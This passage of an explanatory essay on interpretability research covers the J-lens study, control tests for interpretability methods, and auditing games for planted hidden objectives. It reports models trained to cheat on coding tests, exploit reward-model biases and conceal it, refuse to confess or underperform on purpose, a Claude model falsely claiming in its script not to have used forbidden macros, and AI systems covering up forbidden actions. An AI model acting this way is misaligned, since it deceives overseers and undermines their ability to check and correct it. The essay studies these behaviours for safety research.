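Researchers tested the readout on two deliberately misaligned models, so they knew in advance what was wrong with each. They had taught one to cheat on coding tasks. When they asked it for an ordinary program to check credit-card numbers, its readout included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while a normal model's included "code" and "request". But these words had already appeared earlier in training, when the model had only read documents about cheating and had not yet practised it. The words may partly reflect those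 documents, and might not appear in the readout of a model that acquired a bad aim in some other way.

Other researchers had trained the second model to exploit supposed biases in the software that scores its answers, and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model's readout, and the logit lens did not show them in the misaligned model. Nanda was very impressed by this result but noted that such training can make a model think about its special subject all the time, so real hidden aims may be harder to see.

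Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the J-space is enough. A harmful behaviour might become automatic with practice and stop depending on the J-space. A plan may also have no one-token name. For example, the J-lens can show "prompt" and "injection" separately, but someone has to realise that they belong together.

### Training a model on what it would say

If Claude reasons with concepts it is ready to say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it reasons there, even when nobody asks. The researchers tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

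1. Let Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks and interrupt each one partway through.
2. Add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Show the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave, and have it write a thoughtful answer.
4. Delete the principles, and train the model to give that answer from the task and the question alone.

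The training never rewards better behaviour on the task itself. In the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect. One test put it in the position of an agent that had invented a software bug and now had to report on its work. In the other, its instructions told it to deceive a user. Another model scored the responses from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). The researchers then removed J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that the training had made more active:

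| Dishonesty score | Original model | Trained model | Original, words removed | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the words cut the trained model's advantage from 0.18 to 0.03, so they seem to account for most of it. In the second, removing them made both models worse, and the advantage shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. About three quarters of it therefore came from something else. Nanda likes the method but thinks several other theories of how language models work could have suggested it.

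### Nanda's replication

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts to compute the J-lens. Swaps changed the model's reports, but weakly. Tests that told the model to think of something worked moderately well, as did tests in which its unspoken step was in another language. The tests with poetry and multi-step arithmetic failed. Nanda says this could be because his team made mistakes or because the model is weaker.

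The results were ambiguous for questions that require an intermediate fact. Swapping the intermediate fact worked, but swapping the answer always worked better, so the experiment did not show that Qwen was reasoning in two steps. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related.

His team also found that when Qwen read ambiguous text, several Chinese tokens appeared that each stand for a whole phrase meaning roughly "what does this mean". Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun. When the researchers steered it away from those tokens, it praised the egg's nutritional value. This new finding is preliminary, and the team chose the examples by hand.

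Results on a smaller model were worse for the theory. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) swapped the J-space part of the activations in 12 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and none of the model's decisions changed. Swapping the 25 most active sparse-autoencoder features in the same layers cut its acceptance rate from 46.7% to 11.7%. The information that drove those decisions was evidently outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the J-space depends on a model's size.

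### Whether the method or the training explains the result

The way the J-lens works may account for some of the J-space's properties. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength of a direction in the averaged Jacobian is a product of three factors:

strength = average size of its effect × steadiness across later tokens × consistency across contexts

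In the two-entry example, the first entry's strength is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. The second entry's effect has size 3 but a consistency of zero, so its strength is zero. None of the factors measures how much a model's activations vary along a direction. A direction that the J-lens favours can therefore account for almost any share of the variance, so the J-space's small share is weak evidence of a selective workspace. Ostrow and colleagues do not take a position on whether the J-space is such a workspace.

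Butlin and colleagues raise a similar concern about broadcasting. The J-lens picks out directions that have a large effect on the model's output, so it isn't surprising that many parts of the model respond to them. The Spanish passages are harder to explain this way, because nothing in the formula guarantees that a swap will change the name of the language without changing the language of the next sentence.

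Nanda argues that ordinary training could produce something like the J-space. A model that takes several steps to reach an answer has to store intermediate results in the residual stream. Many circuits need to read and write the same concept, so sharing one direction for it is efficient. The model might also have to output almost any concept as a word at some point, and training on those occasions would gradually pull the concept's direction towards the word's direction. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion mathematically, describing the J-lens readout as an average over the model's anticipated outputs.

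Before he read the study, Nanda suspected that such a space existed, but he wrote this explanation afterwards. Butlin and colleagues say the results surprised them and Anthropic. If Nanda is right, the J-space is still real, but we should expect the same resemblance to the brain's workspace in any system that has to reuse its intermediate results.

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, ask whether the parts that receive a broadcast do anything with it. They built small models in which one module knows who holds each object and another knows where each person is. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The researchers replace the first module's message with one from a different story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They then ask where the football is:

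| Answer | What the second module did |
|---|---|
| Room | Ignored the message |
| Kitchen | Passed on an answer that the message already contained |
| Hospital | Took "Bill" from the message and looked him up in its own memory |

Global workspace theory describes only the last of these. In He and Wu's main models, 97% of the answers were of this kind. But they also trained two models that differed only in their training data, and one passed on answers while the other looked them up. Accuracy, ablation and ordinary patching gave the same results for both. Gurnee and colleagues' ablations therefore cannot show which of these Claude does. Their country swaps are better evidence, because a single vector for "China" produced a different correct answer to each question, and it could hardly have contained all those answers.

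### What neuroscience contributed

The J-lens draws little on neuroscience. It combines the logit lens with earlier work on averaged Jacobians, and the definition of the J-space relies on superposition. Dehaene and Naccache say that swapping one thought for another "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Wes Gurnee's early experiments had already shown that the J-lens could find unspoken steps in the model's reasoning, and a study might have ended with that result.

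The theory gave the team further predictions to test, including that much of what Claude does should survive without the J-space. The neuroscientists then suggested experiments from their own laboratories. In one, Claude read about croissants, the Louvre and a climb up an iron tower, and had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but it answered France about five times as often when it had to name a different country. In people, the prefrontal cortex similarly helps to hold back an obvious answer. An engineer with no interest in the brain would probably not have thought of this test.

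This supports step 2 better than the localizers did, but the theory carried over only as a source of hypotheses. Researchers can use the J-lens without knowing the theory. Nanda reports that a coding agent reproduced the method fairly well from the paper alone, and that computing a J-lens for a model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight chips. Anthropic has released the code, and Nanda hopes to use the method to audit Gemini, one of Claude's main competitors.

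## Control tests: trying the methods where the answer is known

The misreading of the car circuit in InceptionV1 lasted for years, partly because nobody had a known answer to check it against. Researchers can get known answers by testing their methods on systems they already understand. Some of these systems, such as a network with random weights, contain nothing to find. Others are machines that engineers designed, so their workings are on record. If a method produces a convincing account of a random network, or misses how a designed machine works, its results on a language model may still be right, but they need other evidence to support them.

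### A microprocessor as the laboratory animal

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. In Brown's retelling (*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, 2014), an engineer would trace the wiring, while a biologist would remove a transistor from each of a hundred radios and test whether any resulting buzz was statistically significant.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a version of this experiment. Their subject was a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, with all 3,510 of its transistors. Its three "behaviours" were the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then analysed the chip as neuroscientists analyse brains:

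| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring map | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Single-unit recording | A few transistors strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel | The five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
| Average activity by region | Rhythms much like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
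| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Some real influences between regions | In Pitfall, the analysis missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that followed the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip computes |

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Doing this to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The rest, about 45%, made no difference.

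Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would generalise to other games. The chip's transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two bits, so none of the 186 is dedicated to a particular game, as a label like "Donkey Kong transistor" would suggest. A game fails if its start-up code happens to need the broken transistor.

The researchers had a perfect wiring diagram and about 1.5 gigabytes of data for every second of simulation, so a shortage of data wasn't the problem. This weakens the argument that complete access to AI models will make neuroscience's methods work better on them.

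But complete access also allows experiments that Jonas and Kording did not try. They ran only whole games, partly because nobody can load custom code into an animal. They say the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, or if they had controlled the code it was running. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have looked for one.

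Interpretability researchers can do much of this with activation patching. Suppose someone ran the chip on 2 + 3 and on 2 + 4, then copied the state of a few wires from the second run into the first. If the answer changed from 5 to 6, those wires would carry either the number being added or the result. The study therefore counts heavily against recordings and crude lesions, but much less against experiments like the swap of Texas for California in Claude. Researchers still have to guess what to swap, and a language model may not have parts as clearly defined as an adder.

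### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using an analysis that was standard at the time, they found voxels that seemed to respond to the photographs. They had tested many voxels and deliberately had not corrected for the number of tests.

Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 units, none of which responds to emotion, and counts a unit as a find if a result that strong would occur by luck only 1% of the time:

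10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false finds

If another 50 units really did respond and the test detected them all, the researcher would report about 150 finds, two thirds of them false. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.01 / 10,000, or one in a million, and reduces the expected number of false finds from 100 to 0.01. But such a strict threshold also misses weak but real responses. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of reported finds that are false.

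The problem grows with model size. Testing each of the 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B at the 1% threshold would produce about 16,000 false positives, and the strongest few would look impressive.

### Random networks as dead salmon

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers are making similar mistakes. To demonstrate this, they gave the language model BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several components of its activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a linear probe predicted this better than chance.

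Correcting for multiple tests screens out weak correlations like these. It doesn't help when a probe beats guessing by a wide margin but would do almost as well on a random network. This can happen because even a random network usually gives the same word the same starting vector. A probe can learn that the vector for "terrible" goes with bad reviews, even though the network has computed nothing about sentiment.

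The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and score the explanation, for example by the probe's accuracy.
2. Make B copies of the network with the same architecture but random weights.
3. Apply the whole method to each copy and score the results in the same way.
4. Calculate how unusual the trained network's score is:

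p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to meet the usual 5% threshold if none of them matches. This test randomises the network rather than the labels, which Hewitt and Liang randomised in their control tasks for probes.

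Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the real BERT, but they weren't statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers may still contain the information, but much of it is already in the word vectors and survives passing through random layers, so finding it there reveals little about what the network has learned to compute.

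A third experiment was more encouraging. Probes on the small model Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the word vectors, and by the final layers they did clearly better than the random ones. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond what was in its word vectors, but less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

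The warning came from neuroscience, but AI researchers have a better remedy. They can test a method on a model with the same architecture and random weights, while nobody can build the equivalent brain, with normal anatomy and random synapses.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Random networks are an especially awkward test for sparse autoencoders, because users often judge autoencoders by how easily people or language models can label their features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder and had a Llama model label each one. The Llama model then used the label to judge whether highlighted words in a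 text activated the feature.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models. In another control, each word got a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The labelling test therefore detects some structure, but in a random network that structure may come from the text.

The features themselves differed. Those in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, which makes them easy to label. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average labelling score is poor evidence that autoencoders have learned something from a trained model, not that they learn nothing from it.

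Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move only a little, and in a third the researchers froze the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. If the usual tests measured whether an autoencoder had found the model's real features, these versions should have done badly:

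| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Ease of labelling | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one attribute without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These versions could still do some real learning. In the second, each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees, and every version trained its remaining parts as usual. But a test that barely separates them from the fully trained method can't show that the method works.

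Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. Real features may be easier to find than these random directions, but the result is a concern for a developer looking for a rare, dangerous behaviour.

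### Several circuits for one behaviour

A network can also have too many good explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a tiny example. The input X is 0 or 1, parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. Now compare the whole network with three possible circuits, setting any part outside the circuit to 0:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
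|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfect on ordinary inputs. Preferring the smallest doesn't help, because A and B are equally small. Only forcing the values shows that the network uses both. If a developer blamed a harmful behaviour on A and removed it, the behaviour would continue through B, much as GPT-2's backup heads took over when researchers removed the name-mover heads.

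Small trained networks have the same problem on a much larger scale. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tried every possible circuit. Eighty-five reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each could be read as a series of logical steps in about 536 valid ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total. One reading might be "at least one input is on, but not both", and another "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first".

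Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Frontier models are very large and do many tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

Larger language models also have interchangeable circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to continue with "D". They used five sets of tokens, four grouped by frequency from common to rare and one mixed. They ran three searches per set in each of five Pythia models and obtained 75 circuits.

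The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections, but the search had apparently picked different samples from a set of interchangeable routes. Connections selected for only one band also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, the connections common to most bands gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Anyone comparing only the diagrams would probably miss this and conclude that the models handle rare tokens in a special way.

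A failure to find a difference is convincing only if the test can detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for answering from memory. Their tests detected the difference in the six models where direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used separate machinery. They also found that a common shortcut can make a circuit look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than it is. The shortcut keeps every outgoing connection of any part in the circuit, instead of only those the search selected.

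Different circuits sometimes do reflect different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits from one version of a task can perform poorly on another version. Researchers can check whether two circuits reflect different mechanisms by testing each on the other's inputs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. If two circuits both predict what a model will do, an engineer may be happy with either. For safety work, it matters whether they still agree on untested inputs or after someone changes the model.

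### Networks with a planted circuit

To find out which search methods can be trusted, researchers need transformers with circuits that they know in advance. A tool called Tracr can compile a short program into the weights of a transformer, but the result is unrealistic, with most of its weights at zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used the compiled transformers as templates:

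1. Match each part of the compiled circuit to a part of a new, more ordinary transformer.
2. Run both on two inputs, and copy the activations of matching parts from one run into the other.
3. Train the new transformer until both give the same output after every such swap.
4. Also swap parts of the new transformer that lie outside the circuit, and train it until these swaps no longer affect its output.

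The collection has 86 transformers, including one with a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit from GPT-2. The first comparison tested five search methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, was one of the best. A quicker method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did poorly, but a refined version was competitive with ACDC.

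Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) extended the collection and reported the latest scores in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*. They trained a neural network on models with known circuits, then had it find the circuits in 16 models it had not seen. Its median AUC for ranking the circuit's connections above the others was 0.946. A second method, fitted to each model separately, reached 0.950. They describe both as competitive with older methods but do not claim that either is the best.

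A method that scores 0.95 can still rank many wrong connections above correct ones. In a model with 10,000 connections, of which 100 belong to the circuit, about 495 of the other 9,900 (5%) would rank above a typical circuit connection. Results also varied between models, and the first method scored about 0.84 or less on a quarter of them.

The benchmark is also easier than a real model because Step 4 trains away any influence from outside the circuit, which removes the backup routes that make real circuits ambiguous. Each model also does only one task, and Gupta and colleagues say that this leaves too few features for superposition. A method that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to do better on Claude, but success doesn't show that it would work on Claude.

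### What to check in an interpretability claim

Researchers have less and less excuse for skipping such tests. *CircuitKIT* (2026), for example, is a software library that combines thirteen circuit-search methods with six diagnostics and matched baselines. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes an exception for exploratory work, which produces hypotheses instead of testing them. Once someone asserts that a model works in a certain way, a reader should look for answers to these questions:

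- How many units, layers, prompts and settings did the researchers try, and did they correct for that number? If they show a few striking examples, how did they choose them?
- How well does the same method do on the same architecture with random weights?
- Has the method recovered a mechanism that someone planted? If the researchers report that something is absent, could their test have found it?
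- Did they change the supposed mechanism in the model itself, and did the output change in the specific way they had predicted? Changing other parts of similar size and activity should not have the same effect.
- Do they get the same explanation with another random seed or another sample of text? If not, do the different versions work on each other's inputs?
- Does the explanation predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, especially of the kind where someone plans to rely on it?
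- Would a simpler method, such as reading the transcript or asking the model, have given the same answer?

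## Safety trials: does looking inside help find problems?

An audit of an AI model can find a problem that researchers planted, find one that nobody knew about, or give good reason to think that the model has no serious problem. Planted problems are the easiest to study because the researchers already know the answer and can check the auditors' findings against it. Auditors who find an unknown problem have to confirm it themselves. To show that a model is sound, they also need to know how often their methods miss problems. Step 4 of the investors' argument, that understanding models makes them safer, depends on finding unknown problems and showing that models are sound, but most of the evidence comes from planted problems.

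### The auditing game of 2025

In early 2025 Anthropic ran a blind auditing game. A red team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The hidden objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even where the score is a mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, describe how its makers instilled this:

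1. They trained it on text that included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor.
2. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

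An auditor who notices that the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe has found only a symptom. The underlying problem is that the model has learned that such habits exploit errors in reward models.

Three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Amodei writes that some of them used interpretability tools productively. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier success at this task "crucially relied on training data access". Anyone who could search the data could find the Oxford documents, which revealed the objective. The developer of a real model can search its training data too, but is unlikely to find a document that states the model's hidden objective.

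The game therefore shows that people can find a planted objective, but not how much interpretability helped them. Four teams are too few to separate the effects of different tools, and no team can play again once it knows the answer.

### Replaying the game with AI agents

AI agents can play as often as researchers like. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one that also uncovered the hidden goal. Agents using a sparse autoencoder could succeed if it had been trained on the model's own training data, including the Oxford documents, but failed if it had been trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder trained on the model's data worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents.

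They tested this in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in English, on general text without the Oxford documents. The agent then investigated with different combinations of tools:

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the NLA | Effect of the sparse autoencoder |
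|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable benefit |
| All of it | Agents succeeded more often | No reliable benefit |
| Only the first stage, which contained the Oxford documents | No benefit, because searching already worked well | No reliable benefit |

Agents did better with only the first stage of the data than with all of it. When they had all of it, they seemed to assume that misbehaviour comes from the later stages and spent their time searching there. Agents with only the first stage often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

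The first row shows the best result for interpretability in any version of the game. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then ran the NLA on the reply and read in its output that adding chocolate was a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none that linked chocolate to reward models.

The researchers had some help that the auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. They placed the NLA just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. After checking 22 reports by hand, the team also changed the marking scheme to give credit for evidence from inside the model. The NLA helped agents explain the odd habits they had noticed, but it did not significantly increase the number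 they found.

### Internal tools against questioning

A single model with a single secret is a narrow test. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. One model always flatters the user, one quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. Each trial ran as follows:

1. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious AI system with one of the behaviours. Half of the models learned from 6,000 conversations, of which 3,000 demonstrated the behaviour. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents reporting that tests had revealed it.
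2. They trained the model not to confess. In the milder version, it learned to imitate replies that gave nothing away. In the stricter version, the training also penalised replies that confessed.
3. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated the model with ordinary chat and, in most trials, one extra tool.
4. After producing 25,000 tokens, the agent made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right.

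The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool, which makes 896 trials per tool. The best tools were ways of asking questions:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
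| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three top-scoring tools achieved those scores only when a second AI model wrote a large and varied set of prompts. When the agent had to think of the prompts itself, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the trials that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

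Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five internal tools: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. Their average effect depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | +0.9 points |
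| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

The four groups are the same size, so the gains and losses almost exactly cancel out. Honesty steering lowers the average a lot because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. The other four tools average about three points above ordinary chat, still far below the best questioning tools.

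Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In the version that was trained on documents and had the milder training against confessing, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 trials with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it found it in 15 trials with each of two questioning tools.

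An agent can also have the right evidence and fail to understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the format of programming-contest problems, which was a good clue, but the agent followed it with general questions about puzzles and code and usually missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have caught it, so using a small model may have hidden some of the internal tools' value.

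The way the researchers planted the behaviours may have favoured both kinds of tool. This narrow training leaves traces in a model's activations that are unusually easy to read. It also suits text completion, because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own flaw may start reciting them. Text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on the models that learned from documents. On the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group a real problem in a frontier model would most resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite another auditing game, in which questioning was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

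*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools for reading activations on unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. Here too, agents with the tools did no better than agents with only the transcript. Anthropic researchers took part in both this study and *AuditBench*, so some of the most discouraging evidence about the company's methods comes partly from its own staff.

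### Problems that nobody planted

Anthropic's audits of its own models have found real problems, in some cases just by talking to the models. Bricken and colleagues' third agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations at once, found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Anthropic then used the agent to assess Claude 4 before release, and it found the "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations drift towards spiritual themes.

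Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on Anthropic's safety tests in 2025, but it often remarked that it was probably being tested. In the best-known use of internal methods, researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, and it misbehaved more often in some of the tests. The J-lens team got a similar result when they removed words such as "fictional". Nanda counts the Sonnet 4.5 study among the cases that shaped his thinking about interpretability. The study showed that the model scored well partly because it suspected it was being tested, which could not have been learned from the scores alone. However, Sonnet 4.5 had already stated its suspicion in writing, so auditors had reason to worry without looking inside the model.

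Claude Opus 4.6 gave fewer such hints. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of suspicion in NLA descriptions from 16 tests. The signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the tests, and on seven of those ten Claude never voiced any suspicion. They also appeared in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic, both of which were about designing tests. The researchers accept that a linear probe, or a direct question to Claude afterwards, might have revealed the same suspicion. They prefer the NLA to a question because Claude might realise it was a test only when asked, or might not answer honestly.

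They also used NLAs to investigate other oddities before releasing Opus 4.6:

- **Replies in the wrong language.** Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before Claude wrote any, as if it took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language.
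- **An ignored tool.** A user asked Claude to solve a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. References to deception appeared only as it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the account of how it reached 491.

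In both cases people had noticed the behaviour first, and the NLA helped to explain it. One case came from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had told the model not to use macros in a task, but it used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. The script showed the false statement, but only the NLA descriptions indicated that the model was trying to mislead whatever would grade its work.

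Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then studied this sort of reasoning by asking Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took an NLA description, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", turned both versions back into activations and steered Opus with the difference between them. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when steered with a random vector. This is better evidence than a plausible description, because changing the supposed reason changed the behaviour in the predicted way.

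These findings gave Anthropic faulty data to repair and reasons to distrust some of its test scores. The published case studies do not connect any of the findings to a decision to delay or withhold a model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* sets the standard that interpretability work should lead to decisions people would not otherwise have made. By that standard, the clearest success is tracing the wrong-language replies to the training data.

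Researchers also use interpretability to investigate failures. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) refers to incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real people and computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has invested heavily in working out why. Such investigations may prevent a repeat, but they begin only after something has gone wrong.

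### What a clean audit would prove

Suppose an audit finds nothing. The chance that the model still has a serious problem depends on the chance beforehand, p, and on the share of real problems that the audit catches, s. If the audit never raises a false alarm:

chance of a problem after a clean audit = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

If a model has a 10% chance of having a problem before an audit, and the audit finds nothing, that chance falls to 4.5% when the audit has the 58% success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*. It falls only to 8% at the average rate on the hardest models, 22.2%. The audit would have to catch about 99% of problems to bring the chance down to one in a thousand.

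Even these figures are too favourable, because they rest on the assumption that planted problems are typical of real ones. Every model in *AuditBench* also has a hidden behaviour, and the agent is told to look for one, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would report a problem in a model that has none.

Anthropic came closest to testing this part of its own procedure in a trial it published in January 2026. It ran its pre-release audit on models it had trained to sabotage the company openly, and reported that the audit can catch such a model. This result gives little reassurance about a model that sabotages only rarely or takes care to hide it, though a failure would have been alarming.

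NLAs can also miss obvious thoughts. In one blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention suspicion. If an NLA can miss something Claude has just written, the absence of a hidden goal from its descriptions is weak evidence that Claude has none.

No published trial has used internal methods to show that a frontier model is free of serious problems. A convincing trial would need many models, some sound and some with subtle faults that arose in different ways, and auditors who did not know which models had faults.

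### The 2027 aim and the change of priorities

In April 2025, Amodei said that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also expected formal checks of this kind to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models.

As of early December 2026, the results are well short of detecting most model problems by 2027, whether that means the start of the year or some point during it. In *AuditBench*, none of the internal tools reached 51.6%, even though the agent could also chat with the model and had ten guesses at a problem it knew existed. NLAs came later and look better, but the published evidence for them covers only one planted objective and a handful of cases from real audits. Nobody has a list of a frontier model's actual problems, so nobody can measure whether a tool finds most of them. Amodei's separate bet on an "MRI for AI" within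 five to ten years runs until at least 2030, so it is too early to judge.

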